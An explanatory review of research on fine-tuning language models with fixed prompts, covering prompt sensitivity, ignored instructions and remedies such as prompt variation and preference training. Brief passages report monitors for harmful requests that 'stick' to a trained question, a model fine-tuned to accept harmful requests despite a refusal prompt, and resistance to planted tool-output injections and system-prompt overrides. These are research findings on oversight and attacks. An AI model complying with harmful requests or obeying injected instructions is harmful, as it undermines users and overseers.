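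Wang and colleagues traced part of the loss to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. With the template, the part of the network they examined gave less weight to the user's tokens and more to the assistant's. Raising the weight on the user's tokens by hand increased the share of keywords that Llama-2-13B retrieved from 92.1 to 93.8 per cent, compared with 95.8 per cent without the template. This recovered less than half the gap, and it slightly lowered scores on a harder reading task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that shifted attention is at most a partial cause.

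*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that SFT sharpens attention on instruction tokens. This may be consistent with fine-tuned models ignoring parts of their prompts, since a model could attend more to the request and less to the document that comes with it.

The explanation based on training data has more support. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tracked how much models relied on supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. Reliance rose at the start of instruction fine-tuning and then fell. They report that scores on standard benchmarks kept improving as reliance fell. A developer who watched only those scores would have missed the problem. In Lin's experiments, success under new instructions also rose before it collapsed.

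As expected, changing the training data changes how much a model relies on its prompt. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models trained on examples with supporting text attended to that text more and relied less on stored knowledge. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) goes further by training a model mainly on documents that contradict its stored knowledge, so that ignoring them gives the wrong answer.

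A model can also learn habits from patterns in its training answers. Answers in SFT data are usually factually correct, so the model gets little practice at giving a false one on request. This may be why the smallest Qwen3.5 model kept choosing the correct option when told to choose a wrong one, although that experiment did not examine its training data. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on instructions that go against such habits, including requests for counterfactual answers.

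### Why instruction-following often survives

Fine-tuning with a constant instruction often doesn't teach a model to ignore its prompt. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case by fine-tuning base models on 1,030 responses with the instructions deleted, so the instruction field was always empty. The resulting Llama-2-7B model still answered the questions put to it. A language-model judge preferred its answers to those of a normally instruction-tuned model 43 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean equal quality, compared with 2.4 per cent for the base model.

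The base model apparently already linked instructions to their answers. Hewitt and colleagues gave it an instruction with its real response and a response to some other instruction. It rated the real one as more probable 80 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent after instruction tuning. Fine-tuning on responses mainly had to make answers more likely than other kinds of text. The result shows that the starting weights can contribute a lot to instruction-following, though the models date from 2023 and early 2024, and a judge's preference is a looser test than IFEval.

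Models trained on a single task usually kept this ability too. A Llama model fine-tuned only on poems, each paired with a request for a poem of that title, could still explain how US states got their names. The exception was a model trained on records of chess games, which answered almost everything with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this happened because chess games begin in only a few ways. Lin's Sokoban answers were even more uniform, with only four possible words, so very repetitive outputs may be a risk factor. Neither study varied repetitiveness separately.

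The trained behaviour also depended on the input. A model fine-tuned on school mathematics used the style of its training data on similar questions and answered most others normally. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found the same dependence in a more practical setting. They trained Qwen3 models to classify conversations with a one-token answer. After training a model to detect harmful requests, they changed the question to "is the user French?" but kept the same kind of conversation. The model kept answering "yes" to harmful requests, which Martin and Roger call "sticking", although it had answered the new question correctly before training.

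New classification questions worked much better on data that looked different from the training set, and paraphrasing the original question did no harm. A company could therefore miss the fault if it tries a new prompt only on unfamiliar documents or just rewords the old one. Testing a new task on documents like those in the training set would reveal it.

Switching the answers from "1" and "0" to "yes" and "no" also left performance unchanged, which seems to conflict with the collapse when Sokoban moves were renamed. The scoring may explain some of this difference. Martin and Roger's measure compares the probabilities of the two permitted answers, so a model whose most likely output was still "1" could get a perfect score. In Sokoban, the model had to produce the new name itself. Martin and Roger largely stopped the model from sticking to its trained behavior by adding a round of training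 on general instruction-following data, which slightly reduced accuracy on the trained task.

### What happens to the constant part of the prompt

An older proposal is that models overfit to their default system prompt. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Instructions*, put a date into the system prompt of Qwen-7B-chat and asked what day it was. The model answered correctly when the date came after "You are a helpful assistant" but invented a date when the real one came before that sentence. They also fine-tuned the model on 2,612 programming problems, but it still failed on one well-known algorithm until they repeated the training with "You are a programmer" as the system prompt.

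Xu and colleagues also report better coding scores with the new system prompt, but their main evidence for overfitting is these two examples and maps of the model's attention. The date example might reflect a bias toward text in a certain position. Since 2024, interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, have run more systematic tests.

Loos and Eberle (2026) investigated where a fine-tuned behaviour arises in *KV-Cache Patching*. As a model processes a prompt, it stores numbers for each token in a KV cache, which it uses to process later tokens. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on twelve tasks, then swapped the KV caches of the fine-tuned and original models. If, for example, the original model starts to answer in German when it uses the fine-tuned model's cache, the new behaviour must come from how fine-tuning changed the processing of the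 prompt.

This happened with conventions such as answering in German or refusing requests. Skills such as extracting data into JSON mostly stayed in the fine-tuned weights. For the behaviours that did transfer, much of the effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template that had been identical in every training example. *The Piggyback Hypothesis* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues) likewise found that a trained tendency can become tied to the shared opening of the chat template, which then carries it over to unrelated questions.

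These results suggest that a model that seems to ignore a frozen prompt may have stopped using what the words mean while still using their tokens to store behaviour. That could explain why a fine-tuned model disregards a changed instruction yet performs worse when someone removes the markup around it. The evidence covers narrow tasks on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the models seemed to rely less on stored prompt tokens with full fine-tuning or higher learning rates. Loos and Eberle did not directly test whether models follow new instructions.

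Whether a behaviour stays tied to its training prompt seems to depend on the prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts, to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins in every answer. They then compared how often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt and under the others. Models trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" also did so under most other prompts, while models trained under some more distinctive prompts largely did so only under the prompt used in training.

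Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. Prompts that moved it further tended to produce narrower behaviour after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model. They also tried first training the model to give its default responses to a "playful" prompt. This cut the later gap between the training prompt and the others from 26 points to 6 for flattery of the user, but only from 62 to 51 for goblins. Distance from the default therefore affects how narrow the behaviour becomes, but other factors do too.

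Fine-tuning under the default system prompt tends to change a model's behaviour under all prompts, not just that one as "overfitting" suggests, so later instructions have to counteract the change. In one test, Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model without a system prompt to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. Adding a system prompt that told it to refuse reduced acceptance only to 26 per cent, while the original model accepted none.

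## Does fine-tuning always make a model more sensitive to wording?

No, fine-tuning on one fixed instruction can make a model's scores vary less when that instruction is reworded, and in small models the improvement can be large. The fine-tuned models that failed completely were given instructions that asked for something different, not the same instructions in new words. A model that ignores its instruction can score steadily across rewordings and still fail when the task changes.

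### Sensitivity as a standard deviation

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measures how much a model's score varies across $K$ instructions that ask for the same task in different words. If the scores are $m_1, \dots, m_K$ and their mean is $\bar m$, the sensitivity is their sample standard deviation:

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(m_k - \bar m)^2}$$

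Before Choi fine-tuned it, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.6535, 0.6382, 0.6393, 0.6528, 0.6351, 0.5684, 0.6041, 0.6639, 0.6372 and 0.6907 on ten wordings. The mean is 0.6383, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.00991. Dividing by 9 and taking the square root gives the standard deviation, $S = 0.0332$.

Nearly half of that sum comes from the sixth wording, so one bad paraphrase can dominate $S$. $S$ also doesn't measure quality, since a model that scores 0.2 on every wording has an $S$ of zero.

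### Smaller models became steadier

In the main experiment, Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes to judge whether a passage answers a search query. All the models had already had general instruction tuning. Choi used LoRA to train two versions of each model on 10,000 query-passage pairs, one with a short instruction and one with a detailed definition of relevance, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Each version's instruction stayed fixed throughout training, without the deliberate variation that methods such as PAFT add.

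In the test, each model reordered 100 candidate passages per query by how much more probable it rated the label "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. None of the ten test wordings matched a training instruction exactly.

| Qwen3 model | $S$ before | $S$ after, short instruction | $S$ after, detailed instruction | Mean score before | Mean after, short | Mean after, detailed |
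|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 | 0.3745 | 0.5244 | 0.5015 |
| 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 | 0.6383 | 0.7240 | 0.7096 |
| 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 | 0.7096 | 0.7405 | 0.7293 |

Sensitivity fell by 54 to 71 per cent in the two smaller models. Choi recalculated the results on 10,000 random resamples of the test queries, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for all four changes were below zero. Before training, the smallest model scored from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the wording. After training with the short instruction, it scored slightly higher with its worst wording than it previously had with its best.

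The 8B model was already steady, and neither of its changes was reliable, because both confidence intervals included zero. But the detailed training instruction reliably left $S$ higher than the short one did, by 0.0103 (interval 0.0021 to 0.0173). This comparison can be more precise because it leaves out the original model's $S$, which is uncertain. The difference had the same sign in all three seeds, and a third training instruction gave almost the same result when compared with the short one.

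A higher $S$ does not necessarily mean worse results for the user. About half of the variation after training with the detailed instruction comes from one terse test wording, "Does the passage answer the query?", whose score fell from 0.702 to 0.690. Eight of the other nine wordings improved. The lowest score across the ten wordings barely changed, from 0.689 before fine-tuning to 0.690 after, so the spread grew mainly because other wordings did better.

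Choi ran the same test on two other models of similar size. Gemma-2-9B went from 0.0086 to 0.0059 with the short instruction and 0.0083 with the detailed one. This is the same direction as Qwen3-8B, but the difference was not reliable. Mistral-7B went from 0.0174 to 0.0165 with the short instruction and 0.0155 with the detailed one, with no sign of the pattern. So the large reductions come from two small models in one family. The three training instructions also differ in both length and detail, so the experiment can't show which property mattered.

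### The scoring method can change the verdict

Choi also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to judge whether products match a shopper's search, this time scoring the model in two ways. In free generation, the model wrote its answer and a program read the label from it. In forced choice, the program picked whichever of the two labels the model assigned the higher probability.

| $S$ for accuracy in product search | Before | After, first training instruction | After, second training instruction |
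|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Fine-tuning appeared to make the model more sensitive to wording when tested with free generation, but under forced choice, sensitivity fell slightly or barely changed. Average accuracy was nearly the same under both methods. Parse failures can't explain the disagreement, since 99.8 per cent of the written answers had a valid label. But Choi reports no confidence intervals for this test, and gaps of a few thousandths could be noise.

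The test wordings also affect the result because they included the instructions used in training. Each fine-tuned model did best on its own training instruction, by about 2.5 to 3.5 points over its average on the other nine. This small format mismatch effect increases $S$. In free generation, leaving the training instruction out of $S$ turns the first of the two increases into a decrease. A company that wants to know how its model handles unfamiliar wording should leave the training prompt out of $S$ and report its score separately.

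### Chat models and their base models

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the words in a prompt affect 50 open models internally, rather than comparing the models' scores. They masked words in a multiple-choice question and recorded how the model's confidence in the right answer changed. This let them split that confidence into contributions from single words and from combinations, such as "green" and "hand" together meaning a beginner. They then changed the template's capitalization and punctuation, for example from "Answers:" to "ANSWERS::", and measured how much the main contributions shifted.

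The index divides each shift by the average size of the contribution, so it runs from 0 for no change to 2. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, so trivial edits altered their internal processing a good deal. The instruct or chat version scored 0.02 to 0.21 lower than its base model in 14 of the 15 pairs, with OLMoE-7B the exception. A further test with paraphrases and reordered instructions on open-ended tasks supported the same conclusion.

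The result depends on how sensitivity is measured. When Qin and colleagues compared the models' final internal states by cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely vectors align, the instruct or chat version was steadier in only 7 of the 15 pairs. They argue that cosine similarity is too coarse, and their own index does track how often a model gives the same answer under different templates.

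Their comparison also provides little evidence about a company's own fine-tuning, which may use only one task and one prompt. Choi's experiment is closer to that case.

### Equivalent training prompts, different side effects

The wording of training prompts can also affect a model's performance on unrelated tasks. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on one task and then on a second, using either the second task's original prompt or one of 20 paraphrases. They tested each model on both tasks and on a third it had not been trained on.

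The paraphrases made almost no difference to the second task but a large difference to the others. In one sequence with Llama-2-7B, the gap between the best and worst paraphrase was 156 per cent of the original prompt's score on the first task and 110 per cent on the unseen task. The ranking would have been hard to predict from the wording, since one of the worse prompts began "Create a concise summary" and one of the better ones ended "create a Summary of the review".

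Prompts that preserved the first task also tended to help on unseen tasks. The best predictor was the loss before training. Training tended to do less damage when it used a prompt under which the model already assigned high probability to the correct answers. Shi and colleagues suggest that such a prompt lets the model use abilities it already has, so training makes fewer changes that conflict with other tasks. Their measurements of the training gradients, the directions in which each task pushes the weights, are consistent with this.

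The researchers turned the finding into a procedure that generates about 20 paraphrases of the prompt, measures the loss of each on a sample of the training data and trains with the one that has the lowest loss. It raised average performance in every comparison, by 0.2 to 4.9 points and usually by less than 3. Choosing the highest-loss prompt lowered performance. The benefit is much smaller than one might expect from the 156 per cent gap, but the procedure adds little compute because it needs no extra training runs. A developer who tests only the target task would see no reason to try it.

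### Why ignoring the instruction can look like robustness

Choi's results appear to conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, whose models were trained on a fixed instruction and usually fell to near-zero performance when given new ones. The results probably differ because paraphrasing an instruction does not change the right answer, but renaming the moves in a game or changing the values of the cards does.

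$S$ would be zero both for Model B, which ignores the instruction, and for a model that understands every paraphrase perfectly. We can tell them apart only by giving them an instruction that changes the right answer.

This is an inference, because Choi did not test changed instructions and Lin and colleagues did not measure $S$. The classifiers that Martin and Roger trained provide some support. They still worked when the question was paraphrased, but they kept classifying by the old question when a new one replaced it.

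The most direct test comes from robotics. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. One of them, OpenVLA, is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model adapted to output movements as tokens. Its developers fine-tuned each version on only ten instructions, each always worded the same way.

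Li and colleagues tested the models with paraphrased instructions and with a wrong instruction taken from another task, while still scoring the original task. If the robot succeeds with the wrong instruction, it did not need the right one. The table shows how much of each model's success depended on the right instruction and how many points it lost or gained under a paraphrase.

| Model and group of tasks | Success that depended on the instruction | Change under a paraphrase |
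|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, different objects | 2% | No reliable change |
| OpenVLA-OFT, different goals | 100% | −10.4 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, different objects | 67% | +1.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, different goals | 100% | −7.2 |
| OpenVLA, different positions | 97% | −38.0 |
| OpenVLA, different goals | 100% | −36.8 |

The first row is an example of model B. OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version of OpenVLA, picked up the right object 96 per cent of the time when given the wrong name for it, because the scene alone was enough to identify the task. Paraphrasing the instruction could therefore hardly hurt its performance. When the same scene allowed several goals, the model needed the instruction, and rewording it made performance worse.

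A model can also use the instruction and still be stable when it is reworded. The $\pi_{0.5}$ model depended on the instruction for two-thirds of its success with objects, yet its success did not fall when the instruction was paraphrased. On the tasks with different goals, both stronger models kept at least 90 per cent of their success after rewording.

The original OpenVLA shows the opposite outcome. It relied on the instruction but was tied to its exact wording, so fixed-prompt fine-tuning can leave a model very sensitive to paraphrase. Li and colleagues removed the 38-point loss by training it further on 210 paraphrases, while the same amount of training on the original wording left a loss of 32 points. The model trained on paraphrases still almost always failed when given the wrong instruction, which shows that it relied on the instruction.

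One weakness is that a language model wrote the paraphrases, and one of the researchers judged that about a third of those tested changed the task. The main results held when the analysis included only the other paraphrases.

Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?*, found a similar gap in robots that learned ten tasks one after another. With the best of eight training methods, average success during training was 78 per cent with the original instructions and 70 per cent with paraphrases. At the end of training, the researchers changed one element of each instruction to specify a different goal. The robot reached the new goal 31 per cent of the time and still completed the old one 45 per cent of the time. Some of the new goals may have been beyond the robot's skills, which would partly explain the low success rate, but completing the old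 goal is what one would expect if the robot ignored the change.

A test from search research would settle the question for Choi's models. According to *Every Clause Counts* (2026), early work used instructions only to describe the task, while later benchmarks such as FollowIR change what counts as relevant and check whether the ranking changes to match. *mFollowIR* (2025), a multilingual version of FollowIR, notes that a model can have a high nDCG and still fail this test because it ignores the instruction or merely matches keywords.

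Choi's nDCG scores come from instructions that all have the same meaning, so they are consistent with both possibilities. $S$ stayed above zero after fine-tuning, so the wording still influenced the rankings, but this does not show that the models would follow a new definition of relevance.

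## How can a model be trained to accept formats it has not seen?

Varying the prompt during fine-tuning is the simplest remedy and has the best evidence behind it. Models trained on many prompts usually score higher on new ones, and their scores vary less between prompts. More complicated methods have added little improvement that is consistent across models. But most of this work varies only the wording around a task, which teaches a model to give the same answer whatever the wording rather than to follow a new instruction.

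### Switching prompts during training

In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) change only the prompts in ordinary SFT. They asked ten language models to write prompts for a task, sometimes with human-written examples to imitate and sometimes without. For each task, they put 400 of these prompts into the training pool and kept 50 for testing. The training program picks a prompt at random, uses it for $K$ consecutive steps (four by default), then picks another.

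They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks of everyday reasoning and the two levels of a reading comprehension benchmark. For comparison, they trained the same model on a single prompt, chosen in four ways. The table shows averages over the five tests. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 test prompts, and the last column gives the share of those prompts on which the model exceeded a target accuracy of 80 to 90 per cent, depending on the test.

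| Prompt used in training | Mean accuracy | Spread | Prompts above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.24 | 8.38 | 0% |
| One written by a person | 81.86 | 4.78 | 5% |
| The one most accurate on the training set | 80.25 | 3.63 | 32% |
| One found by a search for robust prompts (BATprompt) | 81.56 | 3.51 | 34% |
| One found by a search for accurate prompts (ZOPO) | 83.32 | 3.61 | 40% |
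| 400, switched during training (PAFT) | 87.57 | 1.57 | 94% |

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, training on one human-written prompt narrowed the spread on all five tests, lowering the average from 8.38 to 4.78. These figures don't support their conclusion that fine-tuning on a fixed prompt significantly undermines robustness. The model was less robust than it would have been with PAFT, but no less robust than before training. Choi's results on small models suggest the same.

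Training took about 3.1 hours with or without PAFT, and writing the prompts for a task used only about 12,000 tokens. Ten good prompts were usually enough to get most of the benefit.

Some details of the test make the method look slightly better than it is. The table's last row uses the best value of $K$ for each test, though fixing $K$ at 4 throughout gives nearly the same result, 87.46 with a spread of 1.34. The paper also says that the training and test prompts are entirely distinct, but its printed samples show the same prompt in both sets for three of the benchmarks.

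It is even less clear what exactly improved. The PAFT model finished the tests in 1.02 hours on average, compared with 4.75 hours for the model trained on the human-written prompt, and Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to shorter outputs. If the other models often wrote more than the letter the question called for, part of PAFT's advantage may come from the form of its answers.

Some developers of general-purpose models also vary formats. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes three ways of presenting tools to the model and three ways for the model to call them. The developers trained the model on all nine combinations so that it would learn what tools mean and not overfit to one syntax. This explains why they varied the formats but does not measure how much it helped.

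### How many prompts, and in what order

PAFT was tested on new prompts, but only for tasks the model had trained on. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, used a harder test. They trained four base models on 48 datasets, covering tasks such as question answering and summarisation, and tested them on 11 datasets with different kinds of task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People had written several templates for each dataset.

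They also compared ways of arranging the templates into batches, the groups of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which range from 0 to 1, for the two Llama models.

| Templates in training | 1B: average | 1B: worst template | 8B: average | 8B: worst template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per dataset | 0.479 | 0.210 | 0.639 | 0.519 |
| One per dataset, five passes over the data | 0.494 | 0.242 | – | – |
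| All, shuffled | 0.531 | 0.310 | 0.642 | 0.458 |
| All, one template per batch | 0.534 | 0.363 | 0.645 | 0.493 |
| All, every version of an example in one batch | 0.524 | 0.379 | 0.648 | 0.464 |

Training on varied templates clearly helped the 1-billion-parameter model. Its score on the worst template rose from 0.210 to between 0.310 and 0.379, and longer training on one template accounts for little of that gain. The smallest Qwen model improved similarly. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained almost nothing on average and did worse on its worst template.

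That last result may not be dependable. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reports separate runs on the same models in which shuffled templates raised the larger Llama's worst score from 0.495 to 0.523. The best order in the paper was one template per batch, which is close to PAFT's schedule, while the best in the thesis was shuffling. The differences are mostly a few hundredths, so the order matters much less than having several templates.

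Even with the best of these methods, the difference between a model's best and worst templates was still 40 to 57 per cent of its performance, according to Sadrieh and Štefánik.

Training on a variety of templates works better than looking for one excellent template. In the thesis, Sadrieh trained the two small models on the single template that had scored best for each dataset, and neither did as well as its counterpart trained on all the templates. The two models had the same best template on only about 30 per cent of the datasets. The ranking of templates also changed from question to question. On average, 54 per cent of the gap between a question's best and worst phrasing depended on that particular question rather than on some phrasings being better in general.

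### When phrasings pull the weights apart

Each phrasing of a training example has its own gradient, which gives the size and direction of its push on each weight. Ordinary training averages the gradients in a batch, so if one phrasing pushes a weight up and another pushes it down, the two pushes partly cancel.

Sadrieh's thesis found that, in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two phrasings of a prompt produced gradients in opposite directions for 57 per cent of the trainable weights. Averaging the gradients across phrasings reduced their size by about a fifth. The conflict was greatest in the early layers, which Sadrieh suggests are closest to the surface wording of the prompt.

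The 57 per cent is well below what chance would produce. If five phrasings each pushed every weight up or down at random, at least two would disagree on $1 - 2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 94 per cent, of the weights. The gradients also had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Different phrasings therefore teach the model largely the same thing, though they often conflict on details.

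Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, replaces the average with three steps:

1. For each phrasing, set the smallest 20 per cent of its gradient values to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining values and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average only the non-zero values that have this sign.

Here is an invented example with three phrasings and five weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
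|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing A | 6 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Phrasing B | 6 | −2 | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| Phrasing C | 3 | 4 | −3 | −6 | 2 |
| Ordinary average | 5 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Prompt-TIES | 5 | 4 | −3 | −6 | 3 |

Trimming removes A's and C's values for weight 5 and B's value for weight 4. On weight 2, A and C together outweigh B, so B's value is dropped and the push doubles from 2 to 4. On weight 4, the remaining values are 2 and −6. Their total is negative, so only C's −6 is kept, and a push that had almost cancelled becomes the largest in the row. The method avoids cancellation, but a single phrasing can determine the merged value for a weight.

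A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops a random 20 per cent of the values instead of the smallest ones, divides the rest by 0.8 to compensate, and then applies the same sign vote.

Sadrieh measured how much the score on a single question varied across phrasings, counting only questions that the model could answer under at least one phrasing. Replacing ordinary averaging with Prompt-TIES lowered this variance from 0.119 to 0.067 in the small Llama model and from 0.111 to 0.056 in the small Qwen model, while average scores fell by less than 0.01. Both methods used the same kind of batch and the same learning rate, so this is fairly direct evidence that how training combines phrasings affects consistency.

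The benefit is narrow, though. Scores on the worst template hardly rose. When Sadrieh had the models choose among permitted answers instead of writing their own, the variance fell only from 0.170 to 0.151 in the Llama model and barely changed in the Qwen model. Consistent answers can also be wrong. In a hand-checked sample of six difficult questions, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every phrasing for four, and at least one of those answers was incorrect.

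Prompt-TIES lost its clear advantage on the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA is the reason, because its updates may not line up weight by weight. But the small models were fully fine-tuned and the large ones were trained with LoRA, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size. Until someone tests the two separately, a company that uses LoRA has little reason to adopt the method.

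### Penalties for inconsistent answers

Another approach adds a penalty to the loss when a model treats two phrasings differently. PPCL, a method from 2024, compares the model's output probabilities. For two phrasings of one question, its loss is in essence

$$L = L_1 + L_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_1, p_2)$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the ordinary SFT losses, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average output probabilities under each phrasing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

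CoIN, also from 2024, uses a penalty to train the model to produce similar internal states for two phrasings of the same question and dissimilar states for different questions.

Sadrieh and Štefánik found that neither PPCL nor CoIN reliably beat simply varying the templates. On the small Llama model's worst template, PPCL scored 0.316 and CoIN 0.302, while training with one template per batch and no penalty scored 0.363. There were exceptions among the larger models, such as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, where CoIN had the highest average, but only by 0.673 to 0.668. Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune CoIN's settings, which may have lowered its scores.

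Both penalties changed the quantity they targeted, but the change did not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. On familiar tasks, the small Llama model's outputs diverged less across phrasings with PPCL than with plain shuffling (0.024 versus 0.032). On unfamiliar tasks, they diverged slightly more with PPCL (0.088 versus 0.084).

CoIN's problem was that it measured the model's internal state after the correct answer, which is part of the input during training. At that point, the small Llama model trained with CoIN separated questions by meaning far better than any model trained without it. But a deployed model has to start answering at the end of the prompt, and there the CoIN model did slightly worse than the model trained with plain shuffling.

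Sadrieh then moved the penalty to the end of the prompt, where models with well-separated states had tended to score higher. This roughly tripled the separation there in the small Llama model without improving its score, and the small Qwen model's score fell by 4.4 points.

Consistency training may still help when the task is familiar and only the format is new. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trained models on some formats of a task and tested them on five others. Training on more formats generally improved scores and agreement on the unseen formats, with a small dip on one of four datasets. This doesn't contradict the PPCL result, because a new format for a known task is an easier test than a new task. It is also a more relevant test for a company whose assistant does one job.

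In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) search for small changes to the model's internal representation of a prompt that act like a difficult paraphrase, then train the model to answer correctly despite them. This requires no written paraphrases. It raised the worst-case win rate (how often a judge preferred the model's answers under the least favourable wording) by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary SFT, a modest gain for a method that needs a second training loop.

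### Changing the form of the answer

These methods mostly vary the request. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also varied the kind of answer required in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote each of 11,842 multiple-choice questions as a true-or-false statement, a sentence with a blank and an open question, with three paraphrases of every version. They counted a version as solved if the model answered at least two of its three paraphrases correctly.

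GLM4-9B, a chat model with 9 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on different mixtures of training data. The last column of the table divides the share of questions solved in all four forms by the share solved in at least one, which measures how well success in one form carries over to the rest.

| Training | Solved in at least one form | Solved in all four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
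| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| 30% of questions in all forms, chosen at random | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| 30% in all forms, chosen for inconsistency | 90.2% | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| Every question in all forms | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |

The multiple-choice mixture had as many examples as the two 30 per cent mixtures, so extra training doesn't explain the latter's advantage. Training on more multiple-choice questions raised accuracy on that form from 47.7 to 53.2 per cent but did not raise the share of questions solved in all four forms. A company that trains a model on only one kind of question could see its test scores rise for the same reason.

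Converting 30 per cent of the questions gave most of the benefit. Choosing questions that the original model answered inconsistently worked slightly better than choosing at random on GLM4-9B, but not on Llama 3.1 8B. Converting every question doubled the share that Llama solved in all four forms, from 6.7 to 13.4 per cent.

Guessing alone would solve about half of the true-or-false versions, so the first column of results is less impressive than it looks. The ratio is also still low, since even after full training the model failed at least one form of nearly four in five questions it could solve in another. Size helped more than training did: the untrained 32-billion-parameter GLM4 had a ratio of 28.9 per cent.

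The study's main limit is that it trained and tested models on the same four formats. It shows that a model can learn several formats at once, but it doesn't show that the model will then accept a format it has not seen. On BIG-Bench Hard, an outside collection of reasoning tasks, full multi-format training raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 points.

### Making the instruction matter

PAFT's 400 prompts all have the same right answer for a given question, so a model can ignore the instruction and still answer correctly, just as it can with a frozen prompt. Training on varied paraphrases rewards the model for giving the same answer whatever the wording. Training rewards it for using the instruction only when different instructions have different right answers to the same question.

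PPCL and CoIN go further in training a model to give the same answer however the prompt is worded. Both need templates that share one correct answer, and PPCL directly penalises the model for answering differently when the prompt changes. That penalty would discourage correct answers if it were applied to prompts with different meanings. Multi-format training is an intermediate case, because the prompt determines whether the answer should be a letter, a verdict or a phrase, but the underlying fact stays the same.

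A benchmark can reward too much invariance to the prompt. One of PAFT's sample test prompts for the reading questions is just the request "Describe the setting of the article." If the benchmark graded the reply as a multiple-choice answer, a model would have to ignore the request to score.

The random move names in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiments are the clearest case of training that rewards a model for reading the prompt. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to realistic system prompts. They collected 1,850 system prompts that people had written for assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. For each one, a language model wrote about five user messages that fitted it and five that conflicted with it. In one system prompt, the assistant is a duck that may only quack and describe its actions, and a conflicting message orders it to speak English.

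This collection, RealGuardrails, was part of a larger training mixture that included tool use, personas and attempts to override the system prompt. Mu and colleagues compared training on this mixture with training on the same number of examples with generic system prompts, such as "You are an AI assistant". The mixture consistently but modestly improved how well Llama 3 8B followed system prompts.

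A second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), brought large gains. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In about a third of the 30,000 pairs, the rejected answer responded to the same user message but followed a different system prompt. Such an answer can be fluent and relevant but still wrong because it doesn't follow the system prompt given. If the same two answers also appear under the other system prompt, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, a model that ignores system prompts cannot get both pairs right.

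After both stages, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct outperformed the commercial model GPT-4o-mini on all the study's tests of system-prompt following. It also got better at resisting instructions that attackers had planted in material it read through its tools. On the easiest tasks, such attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time before training and never afterwards.

The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from varied system prompts, because the richer mixture differed from the generic one in several ways at once and the DPO stage added new data as well as rejected answers. The 14 system prompts in the RealGuardrails test also came from the same two sites as the training prompts, though Mu and colleagues kept them out of training. Other benchmarks in the study used different material, which makes the overall improvement more credible.

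*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) applies the same principle to personal preferences. It describes training a model on the same scenario under conflicting preferences, so that the right response depends on whose preference the prompt states.

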